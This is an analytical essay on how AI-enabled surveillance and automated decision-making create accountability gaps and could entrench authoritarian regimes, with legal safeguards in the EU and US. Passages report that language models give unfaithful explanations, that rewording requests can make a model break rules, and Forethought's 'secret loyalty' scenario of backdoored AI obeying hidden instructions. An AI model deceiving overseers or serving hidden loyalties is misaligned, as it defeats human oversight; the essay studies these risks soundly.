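Robodebt created an accountability gap with simple arithmetic, not AI, so using only software that people can understand would not prevent such gaps. Automation still contributed to the harm by removing the staff who used to check whether a debt was real.

The scheme's simplicity did help its victims in one respect, because anyone who understood the averaging could show with a few payslips that it had gone wrong. A parent given a high score by the Dutch model could not do this, because even the official handling the case didn't know the reason for the score. Modern AI models can contain billions of numbers, and their developers often can't say exactly why a model gave a particular answer.

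The reasons a language model gives for a decision may not be the real ones. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models were then more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Those models are now old, but an official who asks a newer one why it flagged someone still can't assume that the answer is true.

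When suppliers keep their software's methods secret, they can hide reasons for a decision that would otherwise be available. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, although the judge had considered a risk score from a company that treated its method as a trade secret. The court said judges must see warnings about such scores, but Loomis never learned how the software had weighed the facts about him. In Shanghai, too, defendants see only the software's final recommendation.

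AI could also spread mistakes faster, because a faulty program affects everyone it assesses. Appeals often come too late to prevent harm, as they did for Dutch parents who lost their payments as soon as the model selected them. However, a uniform mistake is easier to prove and correct. Robodebt's victims could sue together because the government had used the same method on all of them. If 1,000 officials had each made a different mistake, the victims would probably have needed many separate cases.

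### Secret use by British intelligence agencies

People can't challenge a system they don't know about. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tried to establish how British intelligence agencies use AI. It concluded that they appear to use it to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data. The likely uses include analysing people's sentiments, mapping their relationships, predicting their movements and identifying targets.

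The researchers had to piece this together from leaked documents, cryptic procurement notices and public statements. In 2024, for example, the heads of the CIA and MI6 said that they used AI for tasks such as summarising material and finding important information in large amounts of data, and that their agencies could not do this without private companies. Privacy International also found that the British government exempts the agencies from many of its AI rules, and concluded that the agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences".

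The findings on the agencies' secrecy are stronger than the findings on how they use AI. Words such as "appear" and "likely" are appropriate because no outsider can confirm what the agencies do, and the research does not show that they have used AI to harm anyone unlawfully. Intelligence agencies also have good reasons to keep their methods secret from the people they watch.

An agency that keeps secrets from the public can still be accountable, because the body it answers to, which Bovens calls a forum, can work in private. British judges review the intelligence agencies' most intrusive warrants, a parliamentary committee questions their leaders, and a special tribunal hears complaints. Privacy International and the rights group Liberty brought a case to the tribunal, which ruled in 2023 that MI5 had unlawfully held people's data for years.

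But these forums depend heavily on what the agencies tell them. Officials misled the Australian Ombudsman even though he was investigating a public scheme with thousands of known victims. If an intelligence agency's software wrongly flags someone, that person may never find out and so never complain.

### An accident or a shield

When nobody understands a system well enough to direct it, everyone loses control of it, including the person nominally in charge, so accountability gaps do not always increase that person's power. The Robodebt proposal that Cabinet approved did not disclose that the scheme relied on averaging, so ministers had less control over the policy than they should have had. The scheme also never produced the savings they expected.

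The same gap can later protect ministers and officials. After the Ombudsman issued his mistaken report, they used it for more than two years to deflect criticism from journalists, the opposition and a Senate committee. They could benefit from this without having planned it.

Robodebt also shows how an accountability gap can concentrate power without any change in the law. An ombudsman, a tribunal and the courts could all check the department, but officials misled the ombudsman, ignored the tribunal's reasoning and tried to avoid a court ruling. This left fewer independent bodies able to stop the scheme.

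One way to tell whether an accountability gap is an accident or a way to protect the person in charge is to ask whether that person could get an explanation if they wanted one. If even a minister can't find out why the software flags certain people, the gap weakens the minister too. But a minister who can find out when nobody else can is able to use the system against people without having to justify it. Iran's vague notices to women appear to fit the second case, since someone in the system presumably knows what prompted each one.

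### Are machines easier to audit than officials?

Some researchers think automation could make decisions more accountable. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that, with the right rules in place, discrimination is easier to detect in software than in people. Officials may lie about their motives or not know them. An auditor can give a program the same application twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and see whether the score changes, but can't run the same test on an official who remembers the first application.

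Amsterdam's welfare fraud program, which the city dropped after bias audits, supports this view. According to Sania and colleagues, tests before and during an early trial found that the program was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch or who had non-Western nationalities. The tax authorities started using their model without a comparable check on its effect on human rights.

But Amsterdam's officials had allowed the tests and were willing to act on the results. Britain's Post Office did the opposite. From 1999 it used an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed false shortfalls in the accounts of the people who ran its branches. Prosecutors used Horizon's records as evidence, and courts convicted more than 900 people. In 2019 a judge found that early versions of the system were unreliable and that staff at the supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts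 remotely without the branch knowing. The system had kept detailed records, but the defendants couldn't properly examine them.

Logs may also reveal very little about what people did, as with the vague reasons police officers gave for their Flock searches. A record that a human approved a decision doesn't show how carefully they considered it. Lavender, an Israeli military system, identified people in Gaza as suspected militants. The army says analysts checked whether each target met its legal criteria, but Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that some analysts spent only about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. In a log, those approvals could look like proper human oversight.

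In Robodebt, the computer's calculations were easier to reconstruct than what officials had known and said to each other. To find that out, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 380 legal demands for information or documents and received more than 958,000 documents, but some questions remained open. Anti-corruption investigators later asked the consultancy PwC for any record of an instruction not to finish a report on the scheme, and none of the eight documents PwC produced contained one.

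The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended measures that would make both kinds of record more useful. It said independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that the government should consider giving a public body the power to audit them. It also called for standards for how officials document important decisions and discussions. With these measures, an automated system might well be easier to hold to account than a large office of people.

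Without an independent auditor, the same logs mainly help whoever runs the system. Bovens traces the idea of accountability to 1085, when William I of England required landowners to give an account of what they owned. Much later, the word came to mean that rulers must answer to the public. A government that keeps complete logs secret can use them to check on its officials, as William checked on his landowners, but the public can't check on the government.

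## Could such a regime become permanent?

The argument's last premise is that the usual ways of removing the controller stop working. The result would be *lock-in*, a state of affairs so hard to reverse that it is likely to last for a very long time. It doesn't have to last forever to matter, since even a century is longer than most people live. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson points out that "forever just isn't at issue", because even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

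### Leaders, regimes and rules

A leader, a regime and a set of rules often end at different times. Stalin died in 1953, but the Communist Party's regime continued until 1991. His harshest rules ended much sooner. Within a few years of his death, his successors had released most labour camp prisoners and were killing far fewer people. Rules can also come back under a different regime. The tsars made Russians carry internal passports, the Bolsheviks abolished them, and Stalin reintroduced them in 1932.

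In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group supplies its leaders and who influences their decisions. On average, a regime lasted about 14 years, twice as long as a leader. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

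A new autocracy can take over the old one's cameras, files and blacklists. Surveillance could therefore keep a population under control for a long time even if none of the regimes that used it lasted long.

### Caplan on succession

The economist Bryan Caplan made a well-known case for worrying about permanence in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He looked mainly at Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China, which were *totalitarian*, meaning that they tried to control almost every part of life. None of them lasted very long in its most extreme form, but he concluded that they could have lasted much longer.

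Nazi Germany ended in military defeat after 12 years. Caplan thinks Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. This is a slight overstatement, because German officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the system. Caplan thinks totalitarian rule ended because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, not because it didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

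Those leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off from such countries, but then it stops learning from them and falls behind economically and militarily. If it stays open, its future leaders keep seeing a better alternative. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because there would be no freer country for its leaders to envy or for it to fall behind.

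Caplan expected better surveillance to make little difference to how long these regimes last. It would help them root out dissent, but the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to such a regime was secret sceptics inside the party, and he thought brain scans might one day expose them.

This is a strong objection to the idea that street cameras could make a dictatorship permanent. It is weaker against software that reads officials' messages and tracks whom they meet, because a ruler could use that to look for sceptics in the party. But even very good software might not have stopped Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms helped bring down the Soviet Union. The colleagues who chose him in 1985 had known him for years, but he became more radical in office, and software can't detect opinions that a person hasn't formed yet.

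Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more, though he admitted this involved guesswork. His estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if only one country remained. If 25 per cent was the most he would give for any number of countries, his overall estimate implies at least about a one in five chance that the number would fall. That estimate depends mostly on the prospects for world government, so it helps little in judging surveillance inside one country.

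### Which exits surveillance could close

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count leaves out those who died naturally or left office under their own system's rules.

| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
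| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Coups seem to be the threat that surveillance is most likely to prevent. Plotters have to sound each other out, and a ruler who can read officers' messages and see whose phones were in the same room may catch them before they act. Police forces already have most of the technology this needs. But whoever runs the system that watches the officers is also well placed to plot.

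In Svolik's count, uprisings removed only about a tenth of these leaders. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that dictators had to follow public opinion or face overthrow, but *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (Caplan, 2007) argues that he seriously overestimated the power of revolution, which fits Svolik's figure. The count may understate the importance of crowds, though, because generals sometimes abandon a ruler during mass protests. In 2011, Egypt's generals pushed out Hosni Mubarak after 18 days of protests. Police AI in China seems to have weakened unrest without preventing the protests of 2022, so current evidence suggests that surveillance makes uprisings less likely but can't rule them out.

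Surveillance cannot stop a leader from dying, but a leader's death rarely ends the regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office and found in 2016 that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. A death can still change how a regime rules. In Caplan's examples, the Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China survived Stalin and Mao but dropped those leaders' most brutal policies.

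Surveillance is especially poor at preventing reform from the top, because the reformer may control the system. Chiang Ching-kuo had run Taiwan's secret police for his father, Chiang Kai-shek, yet as president he lifted martial law in 1987. But dictators who concentrate power in their own hands have more to fear from giving it up. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of them faced exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in regimes run by a dominant party.

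Foreign intervention removed 16 of Svolik's 303 leaders. Watching citizens does little to stop an invading army, and nuclear weapons protect a regime much better.

The table leaves out economic failure because it works through the other routes, for example when a ruler can't pay the army. Caplan thinks economic failure did little to endanger totalitarian regimes. Geddes and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated the danger to autocracies in general, because some studies looked only at whether a crisis led to democracy and missed cases where one autocracy replaced another. Automated policing would save a ruler money in a crisis, but the ruler would still have to pay the remaining soldiers.

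### The odds of lasting a century

Small differences in a regime's yearly risk of ending greatly change its chance of lasting a century. If that risk is *r* every year, the regime's chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*) to the power *n*. The table gives illustrations, not forecasts. Two of its rates, 13 and 2 per cent, are roughly what Geddes and colleagues found for military regimes and monarchies respectively.

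| Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | About 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 2% | 13% | Practically zero |
| 1.67% | 19% | Practically zero |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

The 1.67 per cent row represents a regime that starts with a 5 per cent yearly risk of falling and eliminates one threat that accounts for two-thirds of that risk. Coups made up about that share of Svolik's cases. The regime becomes about 30 times more likely to last a century, but its chance of doing so is still only about one in five. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent, roughly a thirtieth of the rate for monarchies.

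Even 19 per cent may be too high for a regime that only prevents coups. Svolik counted leaders, and a coup often replaces a leader without ending the regime. Preventing coups can also make other ways of removing a ruler more common. Officers who can't plot against a ruler may still refuse to fire on a crowd that wants him gone.

A few regimes could also be far more durable than average. Suppose half of all regimes have a yearly risk of 9.5 per cent and the other half 0.5 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but about 30 per cent of the regimes would last a century, because each one in the lower-risk half has a 61 per cent chance of doing so. The worry about lock-in therefore doesn't depend on a typical dictatorship lasting, since a single powerful one could be enough.

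### Machines that keep the rules

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could eventually push the yearly risk of such a regime falling close to zero. The research organisation Forethought released it on its website in 2023. The paper assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. No existing system meets that definition.

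An institution trying to make itself permanent would begin by storing its goals in AI systems, which, unlike a written constitution, could work out how to apply those goals to new situations. Digital copies can last almost indefinitely if the institution corrects errors and keeps copies in many places. It would then give AI systems the jobs that officials and soldiers do now, so it wouldn't have to rely on people with aims of their own. If it already had overwhelming economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

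The hardest part may be keeping the AI's goals from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting untouched copies of the original system to judge important decisions, or having many systems vote. Suppose each of five systems has a 1 per cent chance of having drifted. If they drift independently, a majority would be wrong only about once in 100,000 votes. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting can't correct a flaw that all five share. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the systems slightly different backgrounds, which would reduce this problem but might not remove it.

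A ruler's death is another possible source of instability. An analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. AI would matter more for preserving the rules than for preserving the leader, because AI systems left in charge could enforce a ruler's wishes long after he died.

Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that goals could be stored and overwhelming power kept, but less confident that drift could be prevented. They claim that such an institution is feasible, without claiming that anyone is likely to build it. In their main scenario, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. A dominant power could also build it gradually, investing first in a few decades of stability and later in centuries, and there might then be no obvious moment to resist.

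*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a newer essay from Forethought, imagines an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Its makers store copies in several places, then reload the original to check that the versions in use still have the same goals. The essay isn't very confident that such events will happen. Another Forethought essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, nonetheless lists AGI-enforced institutions among several developments that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely lasting effects. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considers this kind of lock-in not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

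Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is more alarmed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns that an autocracy run with powerful AI would no longer be limited by what its human staff are willing to do. He imagines millions of armed drones following citizens, and AI companions that shape a person's opinions over years. He also wants to block chip sales to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. But he lists AI companies, after governments, among those that might abuse this power.

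All these scenarios need AI far more capable than today's. Rewording a request can still get Claude to break a rule, so it could hardly be trusted to follow one for a century. Today's surveillance systems still depend on police and engineers. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even if governments hand much more authority to AI, people may keep the power to replace it, and that the loss of control becomes permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it.

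### What a feared ruler can't find out

The more a dictator frightens people, the less he can learn from their praise, because supporters and enemies both applaud. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the *dictator's dilemma* in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). On 21 December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show his strength, but the crowd began to jeer, and a firing squad shot him four days later.

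The economist Timur Kuran explained why such collapses surprise almost everyone. Suppose ten people all dislike the government, but each will protest only when enough others do. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first person protests, the others join one by one, and the result is a revolution. If the second person had needed two others, the first would have protested alone and been arrested, even though the group's opinions would have been practically the same.

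AI could make this problem worse. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2022) that a dictator's software learns from data that censorship and fear have already distorted. If people praise a policy because they are afraid, the software may count this as support. If the ruler then extends the policy and people praise that too, the software will seem to have been right. RAND's researchers warned that local officials can add to the distortion by keeping trouble out of the data.

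One reply is that AI might work out what people think without asking them. Amodei suggests that a powerful system reading billions of conversations could list everyone who disagrees with the government, even if they never say so. Some evidence supports a modest version of this. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used people's Facebook Likes to tell Democrats from Republicans, and their model was right in 85 per cent of cases.

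Those Facebook users had little reason to hide their politics. People in a dictatorship would learn to like pages the regime approves of, although faking every message, purchase and friendship for years would be harder. The software would also need examples of secret opponents to learn from, and fear makes people less willing to reveal themselves. It could learn from opponents the police have already caught, but they may differ from those who hide successfully. There is no public evidence that any government can reliably identify people who carefully conceal their views.

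A ruler may be able to prevent a revolution without judging every citizen correctly. In Kuran's example, arresting the first protester in advance would be enough, whatever the other nine thought. In a country of millions, the police would have to find many such people, and new ones would appear whenever the government did something unpopular. That is still easier than predicting exactly when a revolution will start.

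Misinformed rulers can also survive their mistakes. Caplan blames concentrated power and people's fear of sharing bad news for some of the worst errors of totalitarian leaders. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade in 1941, yet he ruled for another 12 years. The famine during Mao's Great Leap Forward killed about 30 million people, and he remained China's leader until he died in 1976. Ignorance is much more dangerous for a ruler whose enemies can exploit it.

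### Rivals abroad and insiders at home

Some of those enemies may be out of the system's reach. Most East Germans could watch West German television, which showed them a richer country where people also spoke German. In 1989 the Soviet troops stationed in East Germany stayed in their barracks while the regime fell. The Stasi's informers could do nothing about either. A modern government can block foreign websites more thoroughly than East Germany could jam television, but it can't make a neighbouring country poor or control an ally's army.

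Amodei and Caplan both suggest that foreign rivals offer much less protection against a permanent regime if none of them is free. Amodei worries that the world could divide into several autocratic blocs, each with its own powerful AI. None could defeat the others, but each could repress its own people, who would have no such AI to defend themselves. Caplan discussed a similar world, from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and thought it would be more stable than the twentieth century because no country would make the others look bad.

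The person who runs the surveillance may be more dangerous to a ruler than any foreign army. In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran military counterintelligence, led the investigation and used his position to take control of the army within two months. He became president the next year, and the dictatorship continued under him.

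AI might let an insider take over without violence. In what Forethought calls *secret loyalty*, an AI system appears to obey the law or the government while following a hidden instruction to serve someone else. The head of an AI company could order existing systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, and nobody else would need to know. Researchers have made experimental models that show a trained behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. It is unknown whether a secret loyalty could survive careful testing by a government, and Forethought thinks detection could be very difficult.

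A ruler who feared this could buy from several suppliers or divide the system among rival agencies, but that would bring back the blind spots of a divided secret police.

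## Keeping control divided: law, oversight and design

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a serious challenge to a simple ban on mass surveillance. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that governments can guard, but in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Global Policy, 2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and an electric current.

Suppose one person in ten million would use a weapon that could destroy a city. Among eight billion people, there would be 800 attackers, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing such acts. One way to prevent them would be to watch nearly everyone, nearly all the time. He imagines a "freedom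 tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. Software looks for signs of weapon-making and alerts an officer. The Orwellian name is deliberate, and he does not claim that anyone should issue the tags now.

One objection is that whoever reads the surveillance tags also becomes a danger. Bostrom accepts that building the capacity for total surveillance is risky even if nobody intends to use it. If, for example, that capacity cut the chance of a catastrophe this century by 5 percentage points but raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by 10, it would be worth building only if the catastrophe were more than twice as bad as the tyranny. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the argument can't justify total monitoring today, but it counts against promising never to build the capacity for it.

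Governments can often control access to the ingredients for weapons instead of monitoring everyone. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check what customers want to build without any surveillance of people's homes. This approach fails only in Bostrom's worst case, where the ingredients are everywhere. Even for that case, he suggests a surveillance system that can operate only when several independent bodies agree, and that shows officials only what they need. So someone who accepts his argument still has a strong reason to keep control divided.

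### Collecting less

Deleting surveillance records quickly prevents people from misusing them later. New Hampshire requires its police to delete number-plate scans within three minutes unless the plate is on a wanted list. This stops an officer from looking up where a former partner drove last month. He could still add her plate to the list, so additions to the list also need to be checked.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts live face recognition. Article 5 of the Act bans several uses of AI, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the current wording. Police may not use "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces of passers-by against a database, in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

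- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence on the Act's list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the country must have a law allowing it, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They must assess the effect on people's rights, register the system and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. No decision that harms someone's legal position may be based on the match alone.

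These rules would forbid an EU police force from scanning a metro for people who had been to a protest, as Moscow's police did. But they apply only to live identification. That includes identification after a short delay, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. The ban doesn't cover searching recordings days later.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law, one day after the government's side proposed it, that allowed a ban on Budapest Pride and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. The penalty for attending was a fine, far below the AI Act's threshold of a four-year prison sentence. Rights groups argued that the system worked fast enough to count as live recognition and so broke the Act. A huge crowd marched that June anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise people for taking part.

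### Limits on police searches in the United States

In the United States, the main legal limit on government surveillance is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Tokson wants courts to use it to guard against authoritarian government as well as to protect privacy. Under this approach, judges would assume that a camera network will spread and that police will use it aggressively, instead of considering only its current use.

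Under his proposals, a court would oversee police use of AI camera systems, though officers wouldn't always need a warrant for a particular person. They could search recordings after a reported crime, but only for places or people obviously connected with it, and perhaps only for serious crimes. The AI could not report crimes by itself.

The ban on machine-made reports would do the most to prevent selective enforcement. If cameras can't report jaywalking, the police won't have millions of offences to choose from when they want to arrest a critic. The ban might also stop another kind of alert. *Mass Surveillance for Profit* (Schwartzberg, 2025) describes how Flock's AI reports "suspicious" movement to the police.

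The limit on searches is easier to get around, because police who want to search for someone can find an informer to report a crime. The Fourth Amendment also restricts the government, not the shops and homeowners' associations that own many of the cameras. Courts usually enforce it by excluding evidence from a trial, which doesn't help someone the police follow but never charge. And judges may not adopt Tokson's reading. Coin Center sees support for some limit on mass surveillance in *Carpenter* and the more recent *Chatrie*, in which police obtained Google's location data on phones near a bank robbery. But it acknowledges that the breadth of both decisions is disputed.

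Legislatures have acted unevenly. Washington State has required a warrant for most live face recognition and persistent tracking since 2021. Laperruque reports that Congress is considering cutting funding for number-plate cameras. State limits also depend on rules for sharing data. Sania and colleagues found that informal arrangements between camera owners and police gave federal agencies a way around state laws on number-plate data. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) argues that the law has not caught up with a system that can track dissenters.

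### Keeping records apart

Limits on combining records are meant to ensure that each agency knows only what it needs for its own work. A Dutch court enforced such a limit in February 2020 in a case about SyRI, a fraud-detection system.

SyRI could combine 17 categories of government data, including data on people's work, fines, property, education and debts. Agencies replaced names with codes and ran the data through a secret risk model. The ministry then identified the people the model had flagged and could keep their names in a register for up to two years. The authorities used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

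Civil-society groups sued, and the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could help. But it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy, because outsiders could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The groups did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person, which its secrecy would have made very difficult. The government did not appeal.

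The Dutch parliament approved the legal basis for SyRI, but the public never saw the model. A vote in parliament is a weak check if nobody can examine what it allows. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, lists SyRI among systems that parliamentarians discovered only through leaks, but the vote had taken place years earlier.

The ruling did not cover the tax authorities' separate model for childcare benefits. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets groups of public bodies and some companies share data to fight crime and fraud.

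In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police use software to analyse their linked databases. Hesse was using a Palantir product. The court held that police may use such analysis, but that the law must specify how serious a threat has to be first, because the analysis can reveal much more about a person than the separate records do.

Agencies can avoid limits on sharing by buying the data. Congress passed the Privacy Act in the 1970s after agencies had compiled dossiers on people they did not suspect of crimes, and Stanley points out that data brokers now compile much the same kind of dossier and sell it to police. In 2025 Montana became the first state to stop its agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House of Representatives passed a federal bill with the same aim in 2024, but the Senate did not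 take it up. Montana's law doesn't bind federal agents, so they can still buy data about people in Montana.

Barez and colleagues have more confidence in mathematical safeguards than the courts do. One method they recommend, *differential privacy*, adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether any one person's record is in the data. This works well for a health ministry counting the people in a town who have diabetes, but it offers little protection against a police force that wants a list of names. Noise that hid individuals would make the list useless, so the police would turn it off.

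### Limiting automatic judgements

The AI Act bans some automated judgements outright. On *social scoring*, it covers AI that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted. The ban applies if the score leads to at least one of two results:

- people receive worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from
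- people receive worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did

Scoring is therefore legal in many cases. According to *Recital 31*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the rule should not affect lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose. A bank can generally refuse a loan because of missed repayments, but a school that refused a child because of her parents' missed repayments would probably break the rule. An AI version of Meritown's penalties for petitioning would probably break it too.

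The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5 bans practices rather than the technology. This keeps useful software legal, but inspectors can't enforce the ban just by examining a product. They have to find out what the buyer does with it.

The Act also bans AI that relies *solely* on profiling or personality traits to assess or predict whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The word "solely" makes this ban narrow. A program that predicts crime from someone's personality and neighbours would be illegal, but a police force could argue that the ban no longer applies once it adds a past offence to the program's inputs.

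Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets a broader rule that doesn't mention AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that include safeguards. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for the police.

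A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone.

#### The reviewer who approves everything

People often object that a human reviewer may approve everything. The Israeli analysts who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target show that this can happen even when lives are at stake. In a 2022 paper, the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a bad system look respectable.

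The number of reviewers a government employs is a good clue to whether they examine cases properly. To review 14,400 cases a day, it would need ten people working eight-hour days if each case took 20 seconds, and 900 if each took half an hour.

Auditors can also test reviewers directly. Airports test screeners with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images. An auditor could similarly give reviewers case files with known errors and count how many they catch. It would also help if reviewers recorded their own opinion before seeing the software's, and if agreeing with it took as much explaining as disagreeing, unlike in Shanghai, where only disagreement takes extra work.

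Barez and colleagues want developers to find ways to certify that a trait such as ethnicity affects a score by no more than a fixed amount. Such certificates would help a reviewer or court spot discrimination, but Barez and colleagues admit that the certificates can rest on assumptions nobody can test.

### Gaps and enforcement in Europe

The AI Act's biggest gap is that it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by a private company. A camera system that also catches ordinary thieves should still be covered, because it is not used exclusively for those purposes. But governments often describe surveillance of their opponents as national security, and Barez and colleagues note that the exemption leaves room for interpretation. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data has a wider exemption that also covers the police.

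The Act also covers only AI, and its introduction excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people. A register that counts 20 days and then suspends a driving licence might therefore fall outside the Act, as might the averaging in Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR fills part of this gap because it covers automated decisions whether or not they use AI.

Enforcement has barely begun. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026. National authorities handle most of the enforcement, and governments had until August 2025 to appoint them. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found that by March 2026 the official list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. In May the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said that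 countries were still appointing authorities and had little practical experience of the bans. Most of the governments in the consultation saw no need to change the list of banned practices.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents and access to models. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, so the police may face much lighter penalties than their suppliers.

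### Making penalties wait

An error does much less harm if the penalty can't start until officials have heard from the person it would affect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Under a similar rule, the Dutch parents would have kept receiving money while officials investigated them, and the Russian reservist would have learned of his travel ban before he reached the airport.

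Hearings are valuable partly because they are slow. If software wrongly flags 100,000 people and a tribunal that hears 100 cases a day must rule before anyone is penalised, the last person could not be penalised for nearly three years. A government that wants to act faster therefore has a reason to avoid hearings by calling the penalty something else, as Russia does with its "temporary" bans on men who miss a draft summons.

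Rules about what counts as enough evidence can also protect people before a penalty starts. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its officers would not arrest people based on a face-recognition match alone. An even simpler rule might have protected Brandon Upchurch in Ohio, by requiring police to read the number plate themselves before acting on the alert.

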